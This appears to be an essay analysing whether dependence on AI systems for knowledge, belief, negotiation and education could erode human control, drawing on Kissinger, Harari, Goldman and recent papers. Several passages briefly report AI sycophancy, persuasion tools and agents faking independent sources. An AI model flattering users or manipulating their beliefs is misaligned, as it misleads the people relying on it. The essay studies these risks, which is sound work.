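# AI systems as intermediaries in knowledge, belief, negotiation and education, and the risks of depending on them

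## The argument and where it comes from

Computer programs that write fluent text now answer people's questions, draft their letters, bargain for them and teach their children. Since 2018 a former US secretary of state, a well-known historian and dozens of AI researchers have warned that, beyond the ordinary risk of wrong answers, a society could come to depend on systems that nobody in it understands, and so lose control of what it knows, believes, agrees to and teaches. The argument has several steps, some much better supported than others, and a person can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion.

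### One day, four tasks

Suppose a kitchen fitter wakes with a sore back and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. At lunch she has the same chatbot draft a comment to the town council, which wants to close her street to through traffic. She types one line about deliveries and gets back four good paragraphs, including two arguments she hadn't thought of. In the afternoon a program acting for her settles next year's worktop contract with the supplier's program, and she sees the terms only once they are final. After supper an AI tutor teaches her ten-year-old son to divide fractions.

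Without AI she would have rung the pharmacist, or taken the pills and hoped. She would have sent the council two blunt sentences, or more probably nothing. She would have haggled with the supplier by phone, perhaps badly, and heard in passing that he was about to change warehouses. She would have tried to help her son, found she had forgotten how to divide fractions, and told him to ask his teacher. So the alternative to AI is often guesswork or silence rather than an expert, as it is in at least half of these cases, and a fair account has to count that in AI's favour. The losses are harder to see: the half hour of working out what she thought about the street, the supplier's news, and the chance to see exactly where her son gets stuck.

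The chatbot is a language model. Its developers train it on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, then train it further to give useful replies. Nobody writes the rules by which it reaches an answer. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, and engineers who can inspect every one of them still generally cannot tell why the model produced a particular sentence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that such systems have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs, so plausible wording takes the place of weighing evidence. Researchers dispute that claim, but the argument does not depend on it, because a user who cannot tell a well-founded answer from a merely fluent one is at risk either way.

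The program that settled the worktop contract is an AI agent. An agent is typically a language model with access to other software, such as email and payments, and it takes a series of actions for someone without approval at each step. AI mediation occurs when an AI system selects, composes or conducts what passes between a person and a source, another person or an institution. The answer about ibuprofen was mostly selection, the letter to the council was composition, the contract was conduct, and the tutor did some of all three. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. AI could play all three roles in the council's consultation. A model might explain the traffic plan to residents, write their comments on it, and then summarise the comments for the councillors.

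Editors, teachers, lawyers and search engines acted as intermediaries long before AI systems did. AI is unusual because one system, or a handful of similar ones, can now fill all four roles in one person's day.

### Six premises

The argument, put as strictly as its various authors allow, runs as follows.

1. AI will mediate a large share of knowledge, belief, negotiation and education.
2. People will not understand the systems that do so.
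3. Mediation shapes outcomes and does not merely transmit them.
4. Those who rely on the mediation lose the ability, or the occasion, to check it.
5. Control passes to whoever steers the systems, or to no one.
6. The change is hard to reverse.

Premise 1 is a forecast, so figures on present use can support it but not settle it. How well it holds may differ a good deal between looking up a fact and negotiating a lease.

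Premise 2 describes most users today. Applied to the future, it is a forecast, because research into the inner workings of models may make progress. The premise also depends on what "understand" means. A system is opaque when its users cannot assess its workings, its reasons or the quality of its judgement, and they may be able to assess one of these but not another. An opaque mechanism is a worry mainly when users also cannot assess the quality of the result. Hardly anyone can explain how a refrigerator works, but this isn't a worry because anyone can open the door and feel whether it is cold.

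Premises 3 and 4, about shaping and checking, are empirical claims that researchers can test fairly directly. They can give some people an AI draft and others none, then compare what the two groups believe afterward, or they can take a tool away and see what its users can still do. Premise 4 combines a claim about people's ability to check with a claim about their occasion to do so, and either could be false without the other. The ability is a skill that may fade with disuse, while the occasion depends on habit. The kitchen fitter, for example, can read the leaflet in the ibuprofen packet but doesn't, because the AI gave a finished answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines* puts much of the blame on such answers, which show no trace of doubt or conflicting evidence. Some products now show their sources, which again gives users who click on them an occasion to check.

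Premise 5 mixes fact with political judgement. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the concentration of authority in the companies that provide models among the ways AI could damage institutions, which corresponds to the "whoever steers" half of the premise. On the other half, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that people who increasingly rely on AI agents to process information may undergo gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of influence that requires neither a takeover nor malicious intent.

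Premise 6 is again a forecast, and the one with the least direct evidence, because no society has yet depended on such systems and then tried to give them up. A passage in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes overreliance as self-reinforcing and extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have built it in. He and colleagues, however, think early intervention may reverse the dangerous outcomes they foresee. Both views could be right if overreliance becomes harder to reverse over time.

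None of the six premises is purely a value judgement, but concluding that the outcome would be bad requires one, roughly that people ought to keep a real part in forming their own beliefs and agreements even where a machine would do it better. A reader who cares only about correct answers can accept premise 4 and not be troubled by it. The wording of the premises also involves value judgements, since "large share", "control" and "hard" have no agreed thresholds.

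The weak form of the conclusion is that widespread AI mediation will do serious harm: mistakes will go uncaught, skills will decay, opinions will converge, and a few firms will gain a good deal of influence. This requires premise 3 and part of premise 4 to hold in a fair number of settings. It can be true even if AI mediation also brings large benefits and people notice and correct some of the harm. The strong form is that humans will permanently lose control of their own thinking and institutions. This requires every premise, and premise 4 must hold for specialists as well as the public, because a country could still notice that something was wrong if a few thousand competent people kept checking the systems and others listened to them.

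If each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. The joint figure should be higher because the premises are related. If people lose the ability to check, reversal becomes harder almost by definition. Readers can still easily mistake evidence for the weak form of the argument for evidence for the strong form. An experiment in which students do worse once their chatbot is gone is good evidence of harm but barely suggests that the harm is permanent.

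### From Kissinger to "epistemic risks"

Henry Kissinger brought the worry about opacity to a wide public in 2018 with *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in *The Atlantic*. He admitted that he had no technical competence in the field. He started from a conference talk about a program that mastered the board game Go by playing innumerable games against itself, and he raised three concerns. AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context. It may achieve exactly what people asked of it but change human thought and values in the process. And it may reach its goals without being able to explain how.

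On values, he wrote that Go players used to play to learn as well as to win, and that a program with no purpose except winning changes what the game is for. He also asked whether children should learn values from "untethered algorithms". On explanation, he asked more broadly what becomes of human consciousness if societies can no longer interpret the world in terms that mean something to them.

Kissinger's essay distinguishes AI from ordinary automation by saying that automation deals with means while AI sets its own ends. His main example does not support this distinction, because the designers of the Go program gave it the goal of winning and it never acquired another. Its methods astonished people, which is evidence for premise 2 but does not show who is in control.

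He then found two co-authors, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. In a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019), the three warned that trying to halt AI would cede the future to bolder people, and concluded that everyone should accept its growing ubiquity. Premise 1 thus entered the argument as an assumption. Their book *The Age of AI* followed in 2021. The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) read out its thesis that AI will "permanently change our relationship with reality", whether people regard it as a tool, a partner or a rival.

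Schmidt's favourable example that evening was halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by having neural networks search for compounds unlike existing drugs. Kissinger interrupted to say that the scientists knew that it worked but not why, which he took to show how far AI departs from Enlightenment reason. The example is less troubling than he made it, because a laboratory can test whether a compound kills bacteria even if nobody understands how it was found. Schmidt's other example is harder to answer, because there is no such test for whether a child's friendship with an AI has gone well. In that example, parents give a child an AI toy bear, and the bear becomes the child's best friend and learns things that are false or that the parents would not allow.

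People who first replied to Kissinger disagreed about how seriously to take the technology. For Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018), a reporter asked half a dozen people about his essay. Daniel Weld, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Washington, worried that human abilities might atrophy, though he thought machines were likelier to advise people than to replace their judgement. Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, said that AI at that stage was simply a tool, like Google or a calculator. The article added that AI could not match a two-year-old and was limited to narrow tasks such as identifying images, which is no longer true, as the kitchen fitter's day shows. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, advised against relying on such systems blindly. His advice is still sound, but it assumes that people will keep both the ability and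 the occasion to check, which contradicts premise 4.

The concern about persuasion came into the argument separately. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that he marked as speculation, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if software for changing minds improved faster than people's defences against it. His examples included a chatbot that its owners retrain to promote an ideology and a "coach" that studies a target's past conversations and tells a human persuader what to say. Such tools could learn from millions of exchanges which sequence of moves works on which sort of person, and none of them would need human-level intelligence. He also expected people to use the tools on themselves and their own side, which would make it harder to leave the ideologies they already held.

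Kokotajlo himself expected slow progress in persuasion, improving defences, and a net decline in society's collective reasoning that would be real but not massive. He put only a 5 per cent chance on the problem mattering more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He worried about the timing, because a society slightly worse at noticing problems, including problems with AI, might pass the point where it could still act even though nothing dramatic had happened. This is the weak conclusion, with a possible way it could lead to the strong one. He thought it possible but improbable that everyone would have argument-making software and the better case would win. He based that judgement on two decades of the internet, which is thin evidence because so much else changed in those years.

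The historian Yuval Noah Harari put forward the boldest version of the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "Soon most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine," he told the audience, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). A few sentences later he said "maybe most", and he gave no figures. He argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people and will take over whatever consists of words, including laws, books and scriptural religion. But he doubted that thinking is only that, and pointed to feelings that words do not capture.

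Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, objected that people still prize human sprinters although machines go faster, and might prize human authors in the same way. Harari answered with a choice between two financial advisers, one with a life story and one with better advice. His answer works for investment, where the client wants a return, but much less well for a novel or a sermon, where the audience cares who is speaking. His premise about where words come from also doesn't establish a loss of control. Most of the words in anybody's head already came from other people, and a person stays in charge of borrowed words as long as she can weigh them and reject them. To show a loss of control, Harari also needs premises 3 and 4, and for those he offered images. The best of them extends opacity from a single program to an entire institution. AI systems might build a financial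 system too complex for any human being to understand, leaving people in the position of horses now, able to see that they are being traded for gold coins but not to understand what money is.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, brought these arguments together and looked for data. The thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and several researchers who run experiments on AI persuasion. By epistemic risks they mean risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. They identify three main mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harm from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes it less accurate. The second is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the mind for mental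 work that one would otherwise do oneself. The authors hold that AI permits this in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. The third is a feedback loop in which people learn from models, models learn from what people and other models write, and the stock of ideas they all draw on shrinks. The authors believe that this loop is already making ideas more alike and that the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another.

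Persuasion is an example of premise 3, offloading is an example of premise 4, and the mutual strengthening is one reason to believe premise 6. Yang and colleagues make a claim about risk throughout. They describe what AI can do and what may follow, and they urge action before the capacity to respond wears away, without predicting that it will. They also think AI could improve human reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. *AI for epistemics* suggests what that might involve, such as systems that trace where a claim came from and which evidence it depends on, and that find the best arguments on each side.

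Negotiation has the shortest history of the four activities in the argument. Neither Kissinger in 2018 nor Kokotajlo in 2020 considered machines that negotiate for people.

### Writing, print and calculators

Similar warnings are very old, and they have a mixed record. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because learners will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. The king was right about memory, and few people now can recite an epic or try to learn one. But he counted knowledge as lost once people stopped memorizing it, whereas writing let readers compare accounts, correct them and add to them on a scale that was impossible from memory alone.

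The authorities who feared the printing press thought it would break their hold over doctrine, and to a large extent it did. Kissinger counts this as a liberation, because print let the search for empirical knowledge supplant liturgical doctrine. Kokotajlo mentions the suggestion that print helped cause Europe's religious wars. Both views can be true, in which case much of the harm came before the benefit. Print therefore offers limited reassurance, because a change that turns out well over three centuries can include several very bad decades. The verdict also depends on who is judging, since a bishop in 1520 could have described the spread of printed pamphlets as a society losing control of its own thinking.

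When pocket calculators appeared, people feared that children would never learn arithmetic. Adults do less long division than they used to, and hardly anyone regrets it. Many schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand before introducing calculators, so the skill survived where teachers thought it mattered.

This record makes some scepticism about a new alarm reasonable. The people who raised earlier alarms often described the loss accurately but overrated its importance, partly because they could not see what the new tool would make possible. How far this applies to AI depends on how closely it resembles the earlier tools. Plato's Socrates also complained that a written text only repeats itself when questioned. AI compares well in this respect, since an AI tutor can respond to the boy's question about fractions by trying another explanation.

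Other differences point the opposite way. A calculator gives everyone the same answer, anyone with a pencil can check it, and it can't give advice on the traffic plan. Writing and print preserve thoughts that someone has already worked out, whereas a language model can take over the working out. The precedents are therefore relevant mainly to premise 4, the loss of skill, and are moderately reassuring about it. They are much less reassuring about premise 5, because the company behind a chatbot can change what the chatbot tells all its users overnight, while printers could never alter the books people already owned.

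## Relying on a source one cannot understand or check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the evidence and could not judge it if they had. Premises 2 and 4 are that people will not understand the AI systems they rely on and will lose the ability or the occasion to check them. People have long relied on one another in the same way. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because a source says so, without having the source's reasons or being able to check them readily. If epistemic dependence is irrational, so is nearly everything that anybody believes about medicine, physics or the economy. If it is often rational, we need to know what makes it rational and whether AI systems can meet the same conditions.

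### Believing an expert whose reasons one lacks

The classic defence of such trust is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig argues that a layman is justified in believing something if he has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman does not need the expert's reasons. He may not have done the research or have the talent to do it, and he may be unable to assess or even understand the evidence. Hardwig, a philosopher, gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and cannot read the books that support the belief, but he still thinks it is rational. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

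Hardwig also rejects Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, at least as a policy for every subject, because anyone who always followed it would end up with crude and untested beliefs. When doctors disagree, a patient has a hard choice between them, but Hardwig thinks the patient should not read up a little and make his own diagnosis.

This argument partly supports the kitchen fitter's decision to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen. Even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's, and her alternative was to take the pills without advice. But the layman in Hardwig's account has reason to think the expert has carried out an inquiry, and the chain of deference must end with somebody who holds the evidence. For a common question about ibuprofen, it probably does. Pharmacologists ran trials, other people wrote them up, and developers trained the model on the write-ups. *The Epistemological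 Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes language models this way, as reliable transmitters of information that people have already justified. If the fitter adds that she takes a herbal remedy and had a kidney infection in the spring, the model may compose an answer that no pharmacologist has worked out. That answer may be right, but nobody at the end of the chain holds the evidence for it, unless the system itself has done something that counts as inquiry.

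How much this matters depends on what an expert is. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a subject in a sustained and systematic way, whether or not the resulting views are true. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines expertise by results. An expert holds many more true beliefs in a field than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. An AI system could meet Goldman's standard, if "belief" is understood loosely, and fail Hardwig's. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google, also emphasizes results, and holds that a system need not understand truth as long as it tracks truth reliably.

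Philosophers also disagree about whether a trusted expert's word counts as evidence. Hardwig argues that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and add nothing to the case for the claim. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that good reasons to trust the expert are evidence for what the expert says. Almassi's view is closer to common sense, and it implies that a well-tested model's answer would count as evidence too. Both views require good reasons for trusting the source.

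### How a novice chooses between experts

Hardwig concedes that a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that if he has no way to find out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer to them. Goldman takes up this difficulty in the case where two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice has no opinion of her own worth using. She can still use five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two put forward, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

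Outside evidence of this kind can be decisive. Goldman imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot that describes this morning's news without an internet connection is in much the same position as the speaker, and a user needs no expertise in current affairs to see that.

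Track records may be the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view, and they are also where AI does best. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because a claim that is beyond her today may be open to anyone later. Only a specialist can say now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and check. Many of a language model's answers can be checked in a similar way, by running its code or waiting to see whether its forecast comes true. Researchers also publish models' scores on tests in law, medicine and mathematics. AI therefore passes on track record, with reservations. A record belongs to one version of a system, which the company may soon replace. Marchal and colleagues add that most tests of factual accuracy use fixed sets of questions, although systems now work with live sources that keep changing. Many questions also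 never get a certain answer, such as whether the kitchen fitter's street would have been better closed.

Credentials cannot yet justify trust in AI systems the way they justify trust in doctors. According to Goldman, credentials carry weight because established experts have judged that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A model can take the same written exam, but the exam covers only a few hours of work and assumes that anyone who can do that work can do the rest of the job. Examiners base that assumption entirely on long experience with human candidates. A model may also have seen the questions during training. Marchal and colleagues propose that experts test systems against agreed thresholds of competence in each field before wide release, which would be closer to a licence.

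AI systems are likeliest to fail on agreement. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right, and the reason is a matter of probability. Let H be a claim, X the event that one expert asserts it, and Y the event that a second expert agrees. The weight of their joint testimony is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

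The last ratio measures how much evidence the second expert's agreement adds. If she would agree with the first expert equally often whether the claim was true or false, the ratio equals one and her agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose a chatbot endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, and a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The chatbot's endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 75 per cent. If a second chatbot has the same rates but its mistakes are independent of the first's, its endorsement raises the probability further, to 90 per cent. But if the second endorses 95 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false claims that the first endorsed, its agreement raises the probability only to 78 per cent.

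Asking the same model again adds little evidence, much like polling a guru's followers. A rival company's model should add something, but how much depends on what the two models have in common. Marchal and colleagues expect systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives to converge. They also foresee AI agents producing material that appears to come from several unconnected sources. On Goldman's analysis, agreement counts for more if the second expert reached the view independently or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. By that standard, a model that reruns a calculation from the raw figures provides better evidence than one that merely agrees with the result.

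A novice can easily learn about a source's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but the company behind it does better if people keep coming back, and Marchal and colleagues worry that this pulls developers away from users' long-term interests. Checking a source's interests is therefore relevant to AI too, but the result is hard to use. A client can discount a broker's advice if she knows he earns commission on one fund, but it is much harder for her to discount a chatbot's answer that leans towards whatever she already thinks.

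A novice can seldom judge an expert's technical premises, but Goldman thinks she can sometimes see that one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own go unanswered. AI makes this easier to check, since a chatbot will argue for as long as she likes and she can have two chatbots debate each other. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery, but warns that well-coached witnesses can produce them too. A language model's replies are not evidence of mastery in this way, because they are just as quick and smooth when the model is wrong.

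AI could also help people apply these tests to human experts. Marchal and colleagues imagine an agent that assists a layperson in a meeting with a lawyer, doctor or financial broker by explaining jargon, checking the advice for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions. With this help, a client might learn about a broker's commission that they would otherwise have missed.

### Three ways of not understanding

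These tests assess whether an answer is likely to be good. People who say that nobody understands AI may instead mean that users do not know how the system works or do not have its real reasons for an answer.

Ignorance of the mechanism is as harmless in a pocket calculator as in a refrigerator, since anyone can check the result.

Not knowing a source's real reasons can do harm even when the source is usually right. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan and the letter gives the applicant's income as the reason, when the software in fact gave most weight to her postcode. Even if the software predicts defaults quite well, she cannot contest the real ground for the decision, and the bank cannot foresee that the software will go wrong when the neighbourhood changes.

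Relying on a source is most serious when people cannot judge its answers, and the problem is worst when the source really is better than they are. Suppose an AI system has managed a region's reservoirs for ten years and has clearly outperformed the human engineers. One October it recommends keeping the water much higher than any of them would. Given its record, the engineers should expect to be wrong, and they would do worse on average by overruling it whenever they disagreed than by never overruling it. So they defer. But the record covers ten ordinary winters, and the recommendation may be bad only in the kind of winter that comes once in fifty years, so the engineers cannot tell whether it reflects better judgement or a flaw.

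Hardwig argues that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he acknowledges as an expert, and that only someone with the expert's own competence can accurately weigh an objection. This is tolerable with doctors, because other doctors can weigh objections. But if an AI system outstrips every human specialist, the specialists become laymen, and only other AI systems could weigh their objections. The few thousand competent people whose continued checking would block the strong conclusion could then no longer do so.

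Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as it was with the antibiotic halicin, so being outperformed does not always have this effect. The engineers could ask for simulations of severe winters, or build their own. Premise 4 is most plausible where the outcome is rare, slow or disputed, and much less plausible where testing is easy.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers try to recover a model's real reasons in two ways. They read its chain of thought, which is the steps it writes out while working on a problem, and they study the computation itself, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *Architecting Trust* reports that in March 2026 neither method could yet reliably show why a large model had given a particular answer.

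A chain of thought is poor evidence of how the model reached its conclusion. It looks like a record of reasoning, but it may be a plausible story for a conclusion the model would have reached anyway, much as a juror who distrusts the defendant's face might cite the weak alibi. The written steps are still worth reading, because an argument can be sound whatever produced it, and a user may be able to check some of the steps.

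Mechanistic interpretability deals with causes more directly. In causal tracing, researchers alter some of a model's internal signals partway through a computation, and if the answer changes, those signals mattered. Influence functions estimate which training documents most affected a given piece of reasoning. Marchal and colleagues hope that such methods will one day let auditors verify how a model weighs evidence and chooses sources. But they say that the methods are at an early stage and may not work on the largest models, and that a correct explanation might be extremely complex or involve features that match no human concept. How models weigh conflicting retrieved documents was still largely unclear.

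That assessment will soon be out of date. But even complete success would mainly supply the missing reasons, and a person can know exactly why an adviser recommends something without being able to tell whether the recommendation is good. Knowing the reasons would help most when they were obviously bad. If an auditor found that the reservoir system's advice depended on when someone last replaced a sensor, the engineers could overrule it without matching the system's ability.

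### Taking a belief from an AI system

A person has to notice that there is something to check before she can check it. Cognitive offloading is often obvious to the person doing it, as when she saves her passwords on a computer. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a less visible kind, belief offloading, in which a person leaves the work of forming or upholding a belief to an AI system, and the belief then affects what else she thinks and does.

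The paper gives three conditions for a person to have offloaded a belief to an AI system. The dependence condition is that the system's framing, synthesis or recommendation is a real cause of her adopting the belief. The commitment condition is that she goes on to reason from the belief or act on it. The sustained conformity condition is that her thinking stays in line with the system's output later and in other settings. The paper first presents all three as necessary but then says that dependence and commitment may already be enough, so sustained conformity is better read as a sign of an entrenched case. Someone who asks for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decides for herself has offloaded only the work of finding the arguments. But a person can meet the dependence condition while feeling that she has made up her own mind.

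Guingrich and colleagues call belief offloading basic when a belief comes directly from the AI system, and non-basic when it comes through other beliefs the person offloaded earlier. Their example of non-basic offloading is about news. Suppose the kitchen fitter asks her chatbot which sources she can rely on for council affairs. It recommends a regional paper and a website, and describes a rival paper as partisan. She takes the advice, which is basic offloading. Over the next year she forms a couple of hundred non-basic beliefs about planning, crime and the mayor, all from articles by human journalists. If asked how she knows that the traffic scheme is over budget, she will truthfully say that she read it in the paper.

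If the advice was poor, this is worse than two hundred separate risks. If she had picked up the beliefs in unrelated places, each with a one-in-twenty chance of being false, about ten would be false, and some of those would clash with the rest. If the chatbot has steered her to slanted sources, her false beliefs may be numerous, lean the same way and seem to confirm one another. The advice also makes the mistake harder for her to catch. Hardwig's layman checks an expert by asking other experts, but she would check her chatbot against news sources the chatbot chose. Correcting the original belief doesn't undo the others, because even if she cancels a subscription, she won't remember which of her opinions came from it.

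Guingrich and colleagues explain this spread with a psychological model in which beliefs, evidence and perceived norms form a network. A change to a belief with many connections spreads further than a change to an isolated one, and beliefs about whom to trust are among the most connected.

People rely on each other in the same way, though. Without the chatbot, the kitchen fitter would have got her opinion of the local papers from her parents or a talkative friend, and the chatbot's opinion may well be better. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI differs from human testimony because it generates and frames claims rather than merely passing them on, but teachers and newspaper columnists do that too. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how common such offloading is or how long it lasts. The clearest difference is scale, since a friend misleads one household,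 while a popular chatbot may recommend the same two sources to a whole city and so make people's opinions more alike.

### Plausible wording in place of evaluation

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "epistemia" for the substitution of plausible wording for evaluation, which leaves users feeling that they know something without having judged it. The paper describes text generation as a random walk in which a model picks each word fragment according to probabilities learned in training, and nothing in the process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. It lists seven gaps between this process and human judgement, including the model's lack of perception, causal understanding and any stake in being right. On this view, searching documents and using tools only make the system more convincing without closing the gaps, and epistemia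 persists even when the answers are accurate.

This description fits least well where an external check can reject the model's output. If a system writes a program, tests it and discards it when it fails, sounding right is no longer enough. If it writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program accepts or rejects every step without regard to style. The language model may still be taking a random walk, but the user relies on it together with the checker, which does evaluate the output. The paper partly concedes this when it grants that external mechanisms can constrain what a model produces. However, the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to see that the statement means what she intended.

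Search is a weaker remedy. The latest research agents compare findings across several sources and change their plans when the sources conflict, according to Marchal and colleagues, but evaluators still mostly check whether the citations are correct and support the claims. A model can report a page accurately even when the page is wrong, and the choice of which page to believe is the judgement in doubt. No checker of any kind exists for the question of whether to close a street to traffic.

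The two papers also disagree about whether models can monitor their own uncertainty. *Epistemological Fault Lines* denies that they have any capacity to do so. *Architecting Trust* reports early signs of this capacity, but also that models are often overconfident and poor at recognizing what they do not know. The denial looks too strong, but on either account a user who trusts a model's confident tone will make mistakes.

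Better systems don't change the user's side of epistemia, because she still receives a finished answer without weighing any evidence. But if that is harmful even when the answer is correct, then taking a pharmacist's word is just as harmful, and Hardwig has shown that doing so is often rational. Critics therefore need to identify some harm beyond the single answer.

Hila suggests that people who accept reliable results in place of understanding become less able to do their jobs and their duties as citizens, and that if enough people do so, fewer will know the reasons on which everyone else's trust depends. Hila argues that a rational person should understand the grounds for a claim where she can and assess the reliability of the source where she cannot, and that she has a duty to do both in her own field. By that standard, a kitchen fitter may take an answer about ibuprofen on trust if she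 has some reason to think the source reliable, but she should not do the same with a figure for how much weight a plasterboard wall will bear, because that falls within her own field. Hila's argument explains why it would matter if people lost such skills, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Doctors, institutions and brains

The main objection to this worry is that people already depend on things they do not understand. Neither patients nor doctors know how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis, and nobody understands the whole of a central bank. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, believe that AI differs from earlier aids to thought because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends, but doctors do those things too. Anyone answering the objection has to find a difference between AI systems and people.

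One difference is that people know what other people are like. Gutoreva and colleagues describe how listeners keep track of where a claim came from and are alert to a speaker's competence, motives and possible deceit. Both habits developed around human speakers. A patient can often see that a doctor is rushed, and can safely assume that someone who reads scans can also count. An AI system may fail at something trivial just after succeeding at something very hard, with no visible sign of difficulty in either case.

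People do not read each other very well, which weakens this reply. *Epistemological Fault Lines* cites a mock-trial study in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert. It also cites research in which people learned from experience to discount a witness whose confidence had proved unjustified. Users may likewise learn to discount machines whose confidence proves unjustified.

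AI systems also differ from human experts in accountability. A doctor can lose her licence, and Marchal and colleagues observe that the credibility of human experts rests partly on peer review, incentives to be truthful and penalties for dishonesty. A model suffers no penalty, but the law could hold the company that sells it liable. Plenty of human advice also comes from people who answer to nobody, such as commentators and relatives. The lack of accountability is therefore a good argument for new rules, but it is weak evidence that machines can never deserve trust.

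The best reply is that human errors are independent. Doctors train in different places, see different patients and make different mistakes, so a second opinion is worth having. A bad doctor also harms only his own patients, whereas a fault in a popular model can reach all its users in the same week. Even so, doctors read the same textbooks, and Goldman thinks it extremely common for people in one field to take their views from the same few colleagues. Whole professions have been wrong together. A shared fault in a model is also easier to correct, because once somebody has found it, the company can fix it for everyone at once, while correcting thousands of doctors takes much longer.

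An institution such as a central bank may be opaque as a whole, but the people who work there understand their own parts of it. A parliament can question them, and they sometimes talk to journalists. This safeguard depends on people doing the work, so it would shrink if AI systems took over the parts one after another, though nothing in the philosophy of trust implies that they will.

The objection therefore shows that trust without understanding is not irrational in itself, but it does not show that current AI systems have earned the trust people give doctors. That trust depends on evidence of the kind Goldman lists and on institutions that took a long time to build.

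### Conditions for warranted trust

Marchal and colleagues describe the conditions AI systems would have to meet to earn trust. Google develops such systems, so Goldman's test of interests gives readers reason to be a little wary, but the conditions are demanding and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models fail to meet several of them.

A system must first be demonstrably competent. It should pass expert-supervised tests in its field, keep its knowledge up to date, and distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also be able to judge the reliability of other AI agents from which it takes information.

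Its claims must also be falsifiable. On request, it should give the evidence for a conclusion, the tools and criteria it used, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. A user could then treat an answer like a scientific paper with a methods section. For now this condition is partly an aspiration, because it requires a faithful account of the model's reasoning, and a chain of thought does not reliably give one.

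Marchal and colleagues also ask for what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour, meaning truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and readiness to revise. They define these by conduct rather than inner states, so the condition does not require settling whether a machine can be sincere.

A system should be trustworthy, but it should also serve its user's long-term aims as a thinker, which may conflict with what she wants right now. If she gives it her rough notes on the street closure, it might ask what she thinks of the order of her points before it offers to write the letter. Some users will find this irritating, and the paper leaves open how much friction is right and who should decide.

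Institutions have to provide the checks that users cannot make themselves. Proposals include verifiable credentials for AI agents, signed records of who produced a piece of content and how, a public log of corrections to models, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are collections of foundational texts that libraries and universities would vet and protect. Signed records show where content came from, but not whether it is true. More disclosure can also backfire, since some users ignore detailed explanations and others trust the system more simply because an explanation is there.

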